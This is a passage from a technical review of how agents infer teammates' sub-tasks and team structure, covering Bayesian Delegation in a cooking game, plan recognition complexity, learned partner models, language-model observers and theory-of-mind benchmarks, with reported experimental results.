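*T*′(*s*, *a*_Ben, *s*′) = Σ *π*⁰(*a*_Ada | *s*) × *T*(*s*, (*a*_Ada, *a*_Ben), *s*′)

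Summing over Ada's possible actions leaves a planning problem for one agent. The solution is Ben's best response to his model of Ada, and it takes him to the lettuce by a route she is unlikely to block.

If the agents have a *shared sub-task*, Ben imagines a central planner that controls both cooks. Each cook has five actions, so the planner chooses among 25 joint actions at every step. Ben carries out his part of the plan and expects Ada to carry out hers. The joint plan includes passing food across a counter wherever that saves time, so the agents don't have to be told to do it. However, each agent makes its own joint plan, so their actions do not always fit together. An agent also can't tell when its part of a shared sub-task is done.

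The planner in both cases is bounded real-time dynamic programming. It keeps an optimistic and a pessimistic estimate of the cost from each state, and simulates paths through the kitchen to narrow the gap between the two estimates. The optimistic estimate starts as the distance between the objects, ignoring counters. The planner stops when the estimates are close enough or after 100 simulated paths of up to 75 steps each.

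### Testing Bayesian Delegation

In 2020, Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on nine combinations of a recipe and a kitchen, with 20 random seeds for each. They compared it with four simpler types of agent. In the first test, all the agents in a team were of the same type.

| Type of agent | How it chooses a sub-task | Steps, 2 agents | Steps, 3 agents | Sub-tasks completed, 2 / 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
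| Bayesian Delegation | as above | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% / 96% |
| Fixed Beliefs | same priors, never updated from behaviour | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% / 92% |
| Uniform Priors | starts with all allocations equally likely, then updates | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% / 91% |
| Divide and Conquer | rules out shared sub-tasks | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% / 67% |
| Greedy | takes whatever it can finish soonest, ignoring others | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% / 62% |

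With two agents, Fixed Beliefs, which never updates its beliefs, came within 2.3 steps of the full algorithm. That gap is hardly larger than its standard error, about 2.1 steps if the runs are treated as independent. Removing the priors added about 15 steps. In a pair, a good guess about who can finish what soonest therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and watching the partner adds little on average. Fixed Beliefs still takes some account of its partners, because its priors depend on where everyone is.

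With three agents, the gap between Fixed Beliefs and the full algorithm grew to 6.8 steps, with a standard error of about 2.8. Three agents can misunderstand each other in more ways, and an agent with fixed beliefs cannot correct a wrong first guess. Inference becomes more valuable as the team grows, but the priors matter more at either size. Removing them from a team of three added about 22 steps.

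These averages combine very different kitchens. All five agent types did about equally well at serving a chopped tomato in the open kitchen. The hardest case was the salad in the fully divided kitchen, where the agents need each other's help and must agree on a plating order. Fixed Beliefs and Greedy agents often got stuck with one holding the plate and the other the lettuce, neither putting its object down. Bayesian Delegation agents could get out of this by yielding to each other. Divide and Conquer and Greedy agents failed in the fully divided kitchen for a different reason. They cannot represent a shared sub-task, so they cannot plan a handover.

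Wang and colleagues also counted "shuffles", actions that undo the previous action, such as stepping left and then right. Two Bayesian Delegation agents averaged 1.0 shuffles, compared with 17.2 for two Greedy agents. With three agents, Fixed Beliefs had slightly fewer shuffles than Bayesian Delegation (1.55 against 1.64). This was the only measure in this test on which another type of agent did better than Bayesian Delegation.

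#### Unfamiliar partners

The second test paired agents of different types that had never worked together. Two Greedy agents needed 71.1 steps, but a Greedy agent with a Bayesian Delegation partner needed 58.9. For Divide and Conquer, the same change of partner reduced the number of steps from 71.6 to 59.1. So an agent that infers its partner's sub-task can partly make up for a partner that does not.

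Averaged over all four unfamiliar partners, Bayesian Delegation needed 48.3 steps, Uniform Priors 48.8 and Fixed Beliefs 50.0. The standard errors are about 0.8, so the first two are indistinguishable. Uniform Priors needed only 36.6 steps with a Bayesian Delegation partner, which lowered its average. One agent with sensible priors seems to be enough for a pair. All the partners used the same list of sub-tasks and the same kind of planner, which makes this an easier form of ad hoc teamwork than working with people or with agents trained differently.

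#### Human observers

In the third test, people watched two agents in six scenes and judged what each was doing. Wang and colleagues recruited 60 participants online and kept the 45 who answered two practice questions correctly. At each point, they used sliders to rate how likely each possible allocation of sub-tasks was, including ones where both agents worked on the same sub-task. Each participant made 51 judgements. The researchers converted each participant's ratings into probabilities, averaged them and compared them with the model's probabilities for the same scene.

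Bayesian Delegation matched the judgements more closely than any of the four alternatives. In one scene, an agent carried a chopped tomato to a counter, where it could have been about to plate the tomato or freeing its hands to chop the lettuce. After a few more steps, plating became the more likely explanation. Models without updating can't follow such a change. Wang and colleagues chose *β* = 1.3 to fit these judgements, so the comparison is not completely independent of the human data, although nothing else in the model came from people.

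*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) still uses the algorithm as a point of comparison, testing it against a new method on 30 recipes in a simulated kitchen. Two agents cannot share a sub-task in that kitchen, so the comparison does not test the algorithm's handling of shared sub-tasks, which is one of its main strengths.

### Inferring who is cooperating with whom

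Ada and Ben are on the same side, and everyone knows it. Often the observer has to infer this as well. Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2019), in *Theory of Minds*, considered groups in which each agent has its own reward and may cooperate with some of the others while competing with the rest. Their hypotheses, called *Composable Team Hierarchies*, describe how an agent plans in relation to the others. They consist of three operations, which Bayesian Delegation later used in a similar form:

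- *Best response*: one agent plans for its own reward and takes the behaviour of everyone else as given.
- *Joint planning*: several agents plan as if one mind controlled them all and wanted the largest total reward.
- *Replace*: the observer takes agents whose policies are already known out of the game and makes them a predictable part of the environment.

The output of one operation can be the input of another. For example, A may plan a best response to B and C, who plan jointly against a naive version of A. The chain ends with agents that follow a simple policy without considering anyone else. An observer that used only best responses could represent rivals who try to outguess each other, but not partners who give up a guaranteed reward to work together.

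The observer infers hierarchies in the same way as sub-tasks. The number of hypotheses again grows quickly. Three agents can form teams in five ways, five agents in 52 and ten agents in 115,975, without counting differences in how deeply each agent reasons about the others. Shum and colleagues therefore used only the simplest hierarchies in their experiments, and they acknowledge that the method scales poorly with the number of agents.

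They tested it with a game called a stag hunt, in which three hunters move around a grid that contains two stags and two hares. A hunter can catch a hare alone for one point. A stag is worth 20 points, divided between the hunters who catch it, but at least two have to enter its cell at the same time. Stags run away from nearby hunters, hares stay still, and the game ends as soon as someone catches anything. Pursuing a stag is therefore a risk that makes sense only with a partner.

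Thirty-seven people watched nine scenes and rated at three moments how likely each pair of hunters was to be cooperating. The model's inferences correlated closely with their average ratings. A single move was often enough to identify a team, both for people and for the model. In one scene, hunter A seemed to be following B towards a stag, then turned round and went for a hare. That reversal changed both people's judgements and the model's inferences about the whole team.

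The model was usually more confident than people, who changed their ratings more gradually. In one scene, though, people were quicker than the model to conclude that two hunters were cooperating. The model had started with equal priors for all hierarchies, and it came closer to people's ratings in that scene when Shum and colleagues gave cooperation a higher prior. The observer's prior matters a good deal here, as it did in the kitchens.

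Shum and colleagues also compared people's ratings with the single most likely hierarchy. That hierarchy captured the broad pattern but not people's uncertainty, and averaging over all the hierarchies fitted the ratings better. When people had to predict each hunter's next move, the two versions did about equally well, with correlations above 0.7, probably because participants had to choose one move instead of rating several. Both versions predicted people's choices better than a model without joint planning. One weakness of the experiments is that hunters who cooperate on a stag have to converge on it, so an observer who assumed that hunters moving towards the same place were partners might also have done well.

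### Matching behaviour to a library of team plans

An older approach, *multi-agent plan recognition*, starts from a library of team plans. Given a record of everyone's actions, the observer has to work out which agents formed a team, when, and which plan they carried out. Banerjee, Kraemer and Lyle defined this problem precisely in *Multi-Agent Plan Recognition* (2010).

The record is a grid with one row for each time step and one column for each agent. A team plan is a smaller grid that fits wherever its actions match consecutive rows in some set of columns. The columns can be in any order because the plan does not name the agents. A valid explanation covers every cell of the record exactly once. If several explanations are valid, the observer prefers the one whose plans have the highest total value, according to a function that someone has to supply.

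For example, suppose that Ada steps left three times while Ben steps right three times. If the library contains the one-person plans "left, left, left" and "right, right, right", together they cover all six cells. If it also contains a two-person plan with the same actions side by side, that plan alone covers them. The actions alone don't show whether Ada and Ben are working together or separately, so the choice between the two explanations depends on the value function.

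In Banerjee and colleagues' example, four agents act for four steps. Agents 1 and 2 work together in the first step. Agents 1, 2 and 4 then form a team for the remaining three steps, while agent 3 repeats its own plan. The method can therefore follow teams whose membership changes.

For a single agent with every plan written out in full, an efficient algorithm can divide the recorded string of actions into plans. With several agents, the problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a computer can quickly check a proposed explanation, but no known method always finds one quickly as the problem grows, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists.

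The proof uses an NP-complete problem called exact cover. Given a set of elements and a list of subsets, the task is to choose subsets so that every element appears in exactly one chosen subset. Banerjee and colleagues replace each element with an agent that has its own unique sequence of actions, and each subset with a team plan containing its members' sequences. An explanation of the whole record is then a solution to the exact cover problem, so a program that could always explain the record quickly could also solve exact cover quickly. The problem remains NP-complete even if every plan involves exactly three agents and no agent's sequence of actions appears in more than three plans.

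Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2015), in *The Complexity of Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, showed that multi-agent plan recognition can be solved in polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed, as it is when an observer watches two cooks. If the number can vary, the problem is NP-complete, even when the observer sees only a single time step. Banerjee, Lyle and Kraemer (2011), in *New Algorithms and Hardness Results For Multi-Agent Plan Recognition*, found efficient methods for teams that never change and have at most two members. But if agents can switch back and forth between plans, recognising even a single agent's plans is NP-complete.

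The proofs concern worst cases, and a program can often do better by discarding explanations early. Banerjee and colleagues adapted a search algorithm for exact cover so that it abandons a partial explanation once even its best possible completion would be worth less than the best explanation found so far. In their tests on 2,400 random problems with 20 agents and 100 time steps, the saving tended to grow with the number of possible explanations.

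#### Using what is known about the team

Knowledge of how a team is organised can shorten the search further. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Monitoring Teams by Overhearing*, monitored 11 to 20 programs simulating an evacuation by helicopter. Their system, Overseer, had no direct access to the programs' actions and relied on the messages they sent each other. A team of 11 exchanged only about 100 messages in a run, whereas regular status reports would have required about 50,000.

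Overseer used information about which sub-teams existed and which plans each could carry out. When one program sent its team a message to end a plan, Overseer could infer that the rest of the team had moved on too. It represented the whole team in one structure instead of modelling every agent separately, and it performed about as well as human experts. However, it could not represent some situations in which teammates had failed to coordinate and were no longer following the same plan.

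Most plan recognition methods for teams work only after the team has finished. *Team Plan Recognition* (Rieffer-Champlin, 2023) reviewed seven logic-based methods and found only one that worked while the team was still acting. Methods that generate plans with a planner were more flexible than those that use a plan library, but some of them ran out of time as the number of agents or actions increased. Neither kind is much use to a teammate if it produces an answer only after the task is finished.

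*Multi-Agent Goal Recognition* (Thomas, Ramos and Meneguzzi, 2026) describes a program that infers both the teams and each team's goal in a simulated world of stacked blocks. It updates its answer at every step, with 7,154,784 combinations to consider each time. The program uses a neural network that has learned how agents act for a given team and goal, instead of a plan library.

The program first scores each possible team with each possible goal. The score of a complete hypothesis is the sum of its teams' scores, so the program can calculate the highest total each division into teams could reach. If that total is too low to enter the current top ten, the program skips every combination of goals for that division. At the final step it built only 10 complete hypotheses, yet it produced the same top ten as an exhaustive search. The total running time fell by a factor of only 2.4 to 2.9, because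 the program still had to score many individual teams.

The sums are valid only if a team's score does not depend on the other teams' goals. Within a team, the network accounts for what teammates have just done. But if one team steps aside for another, the step can be attributed only to the first team's own goal. This assumption makes the method faster, but it leaves out how one team's goal affects another team's behaviour, which is part of the reason for considering agents together.

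### Adding spoken instructions

Teammates can also tell each other what to do, and an observer can use what they say as evidence. Suppose Ada says, "I'll get the tomato," after her first step, and the observer thinks she is nine times as likely to say this if it is true than if it is false. The observer multiplies the probabilities of the two allocations with Ada on the tomato by nine and renormalizes, which raises the probability that she is on the tomato from 0.88 to 0.99. The probability that she is on the tomato and Ben is on the lettuce rises only from 0.776 to 0.87, because she said nothing about Ben.

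In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied a human who has to collect one of four coloured gems in a maze with a robot's help. Both can pick up keys, use them to open doors of the same colour and pass things to each other, but only the human can take a gem. An observer sees their actions and may hear one instruction at the start, such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?"

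The model treats the human and the robot as a single agent with one goal and one joint plan, so it does not have to represent what the robot believes about the human's goal, what the human believes about the robot's beliefs, and so on. For each gem that could be the goal, it finds the best joint plan and picks out the robot's important actions, such as handing over a key. GPT-3 then estimates how likely a person is to request those actions in the observed words. The model multiplies this probability by the gem's prior probability and by the softmax probabilities of both agents' actions.

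For example, when the request was about the blue door, the human could reach the green gem without help, and the red gem was closer to a red door. People and the model therefore both favoured the yellow and blue gems before anyone had moved. The instruction was consistent with either gem, so the team's later movements were needed to identify the goal.

Ying and colleagues showed 20 such episodes to 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The table gives the average probability assigned to the correct gem at the first, middle and last judgement points in an episode. Participants made the first judgement before seeing any actions.

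| | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with instructions | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| People, without instructions | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Model, with instructions | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| Model, without instructions | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.98 |

People did much better early on when they had an instruction, but by the end they did almost as well without one. An instruction is therefore most useful to a teammate who has to act before the end, and adds little for an observer who can wait for the last step. The model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.965 with instructions and 0.925 without. A version of the model that ignored the instructions correlated at only 0.87 with the judgements of people who had heard them. The researchers chose the model's noise level to fit people's judgements, but the correlations stayed high over a range of other values.

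The maze model assumes that the pair follows a nearly optimal plan, and Ying and colleagues noticed that a few extra steps of standing still could distort its inferences. It also assumes that instructions come from the best plan, so it does not account well for someone forgetting to mention a key.

*Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (Groholski, Gu and Gopalan, 2026) added speech to Bayesian Delegation. New orders arrive while the agents are cooking, and in some tests an agent can't see everything its partner is doing. An agent speaks when its uncertainty about the allocation, measured as entropy, exceeds a chosen fraction of the maximum. In Ada and Ben's kitchen, the entropy is at its maximum before anyone moves and falls to 53% of the maximum after one step left and one step right. With a threshold of 60%, a cook would speak at the start but not after those two steps. The listener multiplies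 the probability of each allocation by the probability a language model gives the words under that allocation.

When the agents could see the whole kitchen, talking made little difference to their speed. When part of it was hidden, talking saved 18 steps on average. This fits the maze results, since messages are most useful when agents cannot yet tell, or cannot tell at all, from each other's actions who is doing what. The evidence comes from two layouts with six runs per condition, and agents could send messages without penalty and every message arrived.

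A language model that received the same information but chose its actions directly completed none of these tasks. *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026) describes a way to combine a Bayesian filter with a language model in a burrito kitchen. The filter tracks which of six roles the partner seems to have, such as preparing rice or serving, and a summary of its estimate goes into the language model's prompt so that the model can choose something else to do.

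## Learning to recognise what a partner is doing

An observer can learn how partners tend to act from records of earlier behaviour, instead of planning for every hypothesis. It does most of the computation before an episode begins, so it can then recognise familiar behaviour quickly. However, its conclusions depend on which partners and situations the records contain.

### Choosing from a library of known partners

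In *type-based* ad hoc teamwork, the observer has a library of partner types and uses Bayes' rule to infer which type its partner is. A type is a complete rule of behaviour, such as "always fetches the tomato", so it describes a partner's role and not just its current sub-task.

Suppose Ben's library contains two types of cook. One always chops the tomato, and the other is equally likely to choose either food. Ben starts with a probability of 0.50 for each. With *β* = 1, Ada's first step left raises the probability that she is the tomato specialist to 0.64, and it reaches only 0.67 by the time she gets to the tomato. Ben is then almost certain of her current sub-task, but he is less sure of her type because the other type would also have gone for the tomato half the time. If Ada walks straight to the tomato in five salads in a row, the probability that she is a specialist reaches 0.97.

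Now suppose that Ada always chops the lettuce, a habit missing from Ben's library. After watching her walk to the right once, Ben gives a probability of 0.995 to the cook who chooses either food, and he expects her to take the tomato in half of future salads. Bayes' rule only compares the types in the library, so a type can have a high probability and still be wrong.

Early type-based systems had to observe both the complete state and their teammates' actions. ATPO (2023) needed neither, but experts had to write out a model of every state, and its largest environment had 4,831 states. *RecBayes* (Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues, 2025) replaced the handwritten model with a neural network and handled environments with up to 970,200 states.

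Their agent first practises with each known combination of team and task, and learns a separate policy for helping with each. During practice it records its own actions and what it sees in a five-by-five window around itself. These records, labelled with the team and task, then serve as training data for a recurrent network, which has a memory of earlier inputs. The network learns to output a probability for every combination. In a new episode, the agent uses these probabilities to mix its policies:

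*π*(*a* | *h*) = Σ *p*(*k* | *h*) × *πₖ*(*a* | *h*)

Here *h* is the agent's history so far, *k* is a combination of team and task, and *πₖ* is the policy learned for it. This agent lets less probable combinations have some influence on its actions, whereas a Bayesian Delegation agent acts as if its most probable allocation were certain.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the agent in two grid worlds, one where a team gathers apples and one where it hunts prey. Each team followed one of three strategies, such as heading for the nearest target, and the tasks differed in which side each member had to approach a target from. The table shows the average number of steps per episode on the larger, ten-by-ten grid. The agent in the first column knew the team and task from the start and had learned its policies with the same algorithm.

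| What the agent had to identify | Knew the answer | RecBayes | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples: task | 33.7 | 66.5 | 411.8 |
| Apples: team | 15.7 | 19.3 | 230.2 |
| Apples: both | 26.7 | 37.4 | 339.0 |
| Prey: task | 17.5 | 78.7 | 457.7 |
| Prey: team | 31.8 | 32.7 | 271.1 |
| Prey: both | 25.0 | 26.3 | 353.0 |

RecBayes lost little time when it had to identify only the team, but in the worst case it took more than four times as long as the agent that was given the answer. Ribeiro and colleagues also report results on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the original teammate. The worst case scores a high 0.85 on that scale only because random behaviour is so slow. The number of steps in that case varied widely between episodes (78.7 ± 185.7), so a few very long episodes probably raised the average.

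The network eventually identified the correct team and task in every setting, and it recognised tasks more easily than teams. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest that uncertainty about the task does more harm, while it lasts, than uncertainty about the team. The network's input also includes the agent's own actions, which may be a problem. In the training records, these actions came from a policy specialised for the correct team and task, so they could reveal the answer. In a new episode they come from the mixture and are a less reliable clue. Even without this problem, the method would cover only teams and tasks that the agent has practised with.

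### Learning from past behaviour without a list of types

In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced ToMnet, a neural network that did not need a library of agent types. Mao and colleagues describe it as learning from many agents how agents behave in general, then using a few observations of a new agent to make specific predictions about it. The agents moved around an 11-by-11 grid with walls and four objects. Some acted at random, while others planned a route to the object that gave them the largest reward.

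Rabinowitz and colleagues also adapted the false-belief test. They moved an agent's favourite object while the agent was on its way to an intermediate target. The network then had to predict whether the agent would go to the object's old location or its new one.

Mao and colleagues cite Jara-Ettinger's criticism that ToMnet needed 32 million samples to infer goals about as well as a six-month-old baby. To receive that many in six months, a baby would need 175,000 labelled demonstrations a day. However, ToMnet needed those samples for its initial training, and the trained network needs little data about each new agent.

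Much simpler models can learn from fewer examples. Dodampegama and Sridharan (2025), in *Generic-to-Specific Reasoning and Learning for Scalable Ad Hoc Teamwork*, predict teammates' actions in a simulated home with "fast and frugal" decision trees. Each tree predicts whether the teammate will take one particular action, such as picking up a book. It checks a short series of attributes, such as the teammate's last two actions, position and held objects, and can stop after any check. Another tree combines these results into one prediction. The first version of the model learns from only 1,000 recorded examples, and the agent revises it when its predictions keep failing. But the designers have to choose the attributes in advance. For example, if a tree used only what Ada was holding, her first step would not change its prediction.

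Labelling also takes work, because someone has to record which team and task each training episode came from, or which sub-task a cook was doing. A program can avoid this by grouping similar episodes without labels. In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) mention clustering demonstrated strategies as one way to build a range of possible partners.

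Clustering could separate the times Ada walks left while making a salad from the times she walks right, but it would not explain the difference. She might prefer tomatoes, prefer the knife at that end or simply want to avoid Ben. A person has to examine and name the clusters. The result also depends on how the program measures similarity. If it compares routes step by step, it may separate a tomato trip with a detour round Ben from a direct one, although the sub-task is the same.

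### Language models as observers

An agent can use a language model's general knowledge about kitchens to guess what a partner is doing, without training on records of that partner. ProAgent, an early example from 2024, describes the scene and the partner's behaviour in text, infers the partner's intention and plans its own next action. This approach is slow because the agent has to query the model at every decision.

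*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, only while developing the agent. GPT-4o writes two decision trees for Overcooked-AI. The first predicts the partner's current skill, such as "pick up an onion" or "deliver soup", and the second uses that prediction to choose a skill for the agent. GPT-4o translates both trees into Python code, which then plays with a partner. The model reads a summary of what happened, identifies a branch that caused trouble and proposes a correction. The new version replaces the previous best if it scores at least as well. After ten rounds, the agent plays without the language model.

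The rules are easy to read. One early version predicts that a partner holding an onion is about to put it in the pot, and that a partner holding soup is about to deliver it. These are fairly safe guesses, since the object in someone's hands reveals most of the sub-task. A partner with empty hands is harder to predict, and the rule assumes they are going for an onion unless their recent behaviour suggests otherwise. The trees take held objects, pots and recent skills as input, but not positions, so in the salad kitchen such a tree could not use Ada's step left to distinguish the tomato from the lettuce.

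Zhang and colleagues developed each agent with one artificial partner and tested it with others it had not met. The six possible partners included agents trained by self-play, agents trained with varied populations and one that imitates human players. They also tested two simplified versions of the method. In one, GPT-4o first writes the prediction tree, but the agent does not use the predictions when it plays. The other has no prediction tree. The table gives the average reward per episode over both player positions.

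| Layout | Full method | Predictions unused in play | No prediction tree | ProAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 181 | 176 | 167 | 170 |
| Coordination Ring | 164 | 169 | 155 | 147 |
| Counter Circuit | 117 | 112 | 106 | 107 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 257 | 262 | 251 | 243 |
| Forced Coordination | 49 | 55 | 47 | 45 |
| Average | 154 | 155 | 145 | 142 |

The full method did 35.4% better than the average of the eight methods Zhang and colleagues compared it with. That average includes some weak competitors, and the advantage over ProAgent was about 8%. Surprisingly, using predictions of what the partner was doing during play gave no overall benefit with artificial partners. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these partners' actions may have been too hard to interpret. Reasoning about the partner does seem to have helped GPT-4o write better rules.

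When 20 volunteers played with the three versions, the full method earned the highest average reward in all five layouts, though not all the differences were statistically significant. ProAgent was not included because its delays made real-time play with people impractical. Prediction may be more useful with people because their behaviour is easier to understand, but the experiment measured reward, not how often the agent correctly identified the volunteers' sub-tasks.

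*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) directly measures how accurately its method predicts a partner's actions. A language model writes several small programs that could have produced the partner's observed actions. A sampling method gives more weight to programs that fit the evidence, and the weighted programs are used to predict what the partner will do next. In simulated grids and homes, accuracy improved by up to 50% over other methods. Programs suit routines such as "fetch, chop, return, repeat", but the method also worked for some agents whose behaviour did not come from a program.

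### What a partner can do and what it will do

An observer can also use itself as a model. Ben might ask which sub-task would make him step left, and assume Ada is doing that sub-task when she steps left. This works badly if Ada cannot do everything Ben can. She might leave the lettuce because she has decided to do tomatoes, or because she cannot handle lettuce. Tisnikar and colleagues try to identify a partner's limits so that an agent can use this knowledge in later tasks.

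Their method represents a partner as a list of abilities, each marked as present or absent. The agent knows the goal of a finished task and how both partners behaved. It samples possible lists of abilities, plans the task under each one and keeps the lists whose plans resemble what happened. It then marks an ability as present if more than half of the lists kept so far do. Before the next task, the agent uses this estimate to plan for both partners but carries out only its own part of the plan.

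This worked well in a simulated home where actions had different costs and the planner had a clear preference among plans. After five tasks, the estimated abilities were almost entirely correct. The simulated human had to correct about 75% of the robot's actions at first, but this fell below 5% for a partner with few abilities and below 30% for one with many. Some of the remaining corrections were about the order of actions, not who should do them.

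The results were weaker in an Overcooked-style kitchen with chopping, plates and ten possible abilities. After five tasks with simulated partners, the agent was still wrong about 18% to 20% of the abilities. It assigned its partners fewer actions they could not perform, but for two of the three partner types it needed about as many corrections as at the start. It had learned what these partners could do, but not which of several equally good plans they would choose.

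In the salad kitchen, for example, Ada and Ben can divide the work in two ways that take the same time if both can handle either food. Knowing Ada's abilities therefore leaves each division with a probability of 0.50. Her abilities show which job she is doing only if she cannot do one of the two.

Abilities are also harder to infer when there are several good plans. Suppose Ada can do everything and fetches the tomato. When the agent tests the correct hypothesis, its planner happens to send her to the lettuce, so the agent rejects that hypothesis. If it then tests the false hypothesis that she cannot handle lettuce, the planner sends her to the tomato and the agent accepts it. To avoid this mistake, Tisnikar and colleagues developed a second version that generates up to 50 different plans for each hypothesis and keeps the hypothesis if any of them resembles the observed behaviour.

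They compared the two versions on 225 recorded games by 15 people, whose abilities the game restricted in three ways.

| Abilities removed | Error with one plan | Error with many plans |
|---|---|---|
| Handling vegetables | 0.49 | 0.29 |
| Cutting and delivering | 0.75 | 0.39 |
| Handling plates and delivering | 0.46 | 0.27 |

The error is the fraction of the ten abilities that the method got wrong. Considering many plans clearly helped. But handling vegetables accounts for three of the ten abilities (lettuce, onion and tomato), and handling plates and delivering accounts for another three (two plates and delivery). An observer that always assumed a partner could do everything would therefore have an error of 0.30 in both cases, hardly worse than 0.29 and 0.27. So with human players, the better version avoided most of the damage from wrong inferences but learned little about what those players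 could not do.

### Why a high team score is not enough

Suppose Ben always goes to the lettuce without looking at Ada. They still make the salad as fast as possible if she habitually chops the tomato, or if she watches him and takes whatever he leaves. Their score is perfect in both cases, although Ben has inferred nothing. Zhang and colleagues' results are another reason for caution in treating a high score as evidence of inference. Their agent without a prediction tree averaged slightly more than ProAgent, which is designed to infer its partner's intentions.

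One way to test for inference is to ask the agent what a new partner is doing and check the answer. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes a test in which the agent predicts the next state of an Overcooked-AI kitchen, and the researchers use the partner's predicted change of position to work out which action the agent expected. The partners in such a test must be absent from the training data. The agent must also do better than a constant guess, because if 90% of the cooks go for the tomato, an observer that always answers "tomato" is right 90% of the time.

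Predicting a partner's next action is also easier than identifying its sub-task, because fetching the tomato and fetching a cucumber beside it involve the same steps. A test of sub-task inference should therefore require identifying the sub-task before the partner picks anything up.

Another approach is to change the partner halfway through. Suppose Ada switches to the lettuce after several salads. Ben will keep colliding with her if he has only learned to go right, but will soon change sides if he is watching her. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025) used this kind of test with partners of different abilities in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*. Halfway through a 600-step episode of Overcooked-AI, they replaced a partner who was faster at preparing ingredients with one who was faster at serving, or the reverse. They then measured the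 effect on soup production and on the agent's memory.

The agent had a recurrent network but no component for modelling partners, and it was rewarded only for soup. It could decide which of the two sub-tasks its partner worked on. After training with varied partners, it tended to give new partners the sub-task they were faster at. It also received more reward than either a network without memory or one trained with a single partner.

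Mon-Williams and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, called *linear probes*, to predict the partner's speed at each sub-task from the memory of the agent's network. The probes did no better than chance at the start of an episode but improved as the agent gained experience of its partner. They worked best when the agent had trained with varied partners and could assign their work, and much less well when it had no control over what its partner did. This suggests that an agent learns more about a partner when it can use the information.

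However, the probes became more accurate in every version, even where the agent could not assign work. Finding information in a network's memory does not show that the agent uses it, but the evidence is more convincing here because the agent's decisions also matched its partners' strengths. The experiment shows that an agent can learn about a partner's *abilities* without special machinery, but the agent never had to infer which sub-task its partner was doing, because it assigned the sub-tasks itself.

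### Benchmarks for inferring what several agents want

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) tests models as outside observers. It contains 225 interactions between two simulated people in a home and 900 multiple-choice questions, each with three options. A model receives part of each interaction as video and the rest as text or conversation. A third of the questions are about what someone believes, a third about whether someone is helping, hindering or acting independently, and a third about what one person thinks the other wants.

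In one example, Kevin looks for a magazine in a cabinet Jessica suggested, but it isn't there, and the model has to work out her purpose. The question includes the fact that she knew what was in the cabinet, because otherwise she might have been trying to help and made a mistake. This makes the answer clear but removes some of the uncertainty an observer would normally face.

People answered almost perfectly, while models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro were unreliable. Shi and colleagues' method, LIMP, did significantly better than these models. It uses language models to combine the video and text into one description and to turn each answer into a hypothesis about beliefs and goals. It then estimates how likely the observed actions and words would be under each hypothesis, as in inverse planning. These results are from 2024 and don't show how well current models would do.

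The benchmark is also narrow. *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that it covers only two agents and three social goals, and *MindPower* (2025) notes that it does not require a model to correct its beliefs or help anyone. A comparison in *SoMi-ToM* (2025) shows that similar tests of interactions between agents usually take an outsider's view as well. A model can do well on these tests without having to decide what to do while still uncertain.

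*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) describes a test in which a model uses sights, sounds, digital information and earlier behaviour to infer the goal of a person wearing recording equipment. The test contains 3,477 recordings from 348 people, all made from the wearer's point of view. When models had to generate a goal as free text, it was relevant only 55% of the time. Each recording has one wearer, so the models do not have to infer how a team has divided its work.

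*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) requires models to act on what they infer. Its 300 tasks take place in a simulated home where agents have different information and can exchange only limited messages. On the hardest tasks, seven leading models correctly answered an average of 45.0% of direct questions about beliefs, but none completed any of these tasks in all three attempts. A model may therefore infer another agent's beliefs correctly and still fail to act on them. The task results do not show where each attempt went wrong, because a model can also fail through poor planning.

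High scores in cooking games need the same caution. In *DuoCook*, the best of five models, GPT-6 Astra, completed 35.0% of the orders, while a scripted program that was given the exact location of every station completed 21.3%. But one model controls both cooks. Before each decision, it receives a text that names the other cook's current operation and destination, so it never has to infer what its partner is doing.

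## How division of labour arises between agents trained together

Agents that train together often split the work without being assigned roles. An observer who knows when this happens can choose better priors about each agent's sub-task.

### From a shared reward to separate jobs

Suppose Ada and Ben are now two learning programs. In each episode both choose a food at the start, and they share a reward of 1 if they choose different foods and 0 if they choose the same one. Ada chooses the tomato with probability *p* and Ben with probability *q*, so the expected reward is

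*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

For Ada, the tomato is worth 1 − *q*, the probability that Ben leaves it for her, and the lettuce is worth *q*. If Ben is equally likely to take either food, both are worth 0.5 and she has no preference. If he becomes even slightly more likely to take the lettuce, her best response is to take the tomato. The more often she does so, the more reason Ben has to take the lettuce.

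Learning programs usually move towards the better choice in small steps. Suppose Ada's probability of choosing the tomato happens to start at 0.52 and Ben's at 0.50. After each round, both change this probability by a tenth of the difference in value between the two foods.

| Round | Ada chooses the tomato | Ben chooses the tomato | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
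| 20 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| 22 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Little happens in the first ten rounds, and then the roles form quickly. If Ada had started at 0.48, she would have ended up with the lettuce. The roles therefore depend partly on chance, so an observer who has studied one trained pair can't assume that the next pair has the same habits.

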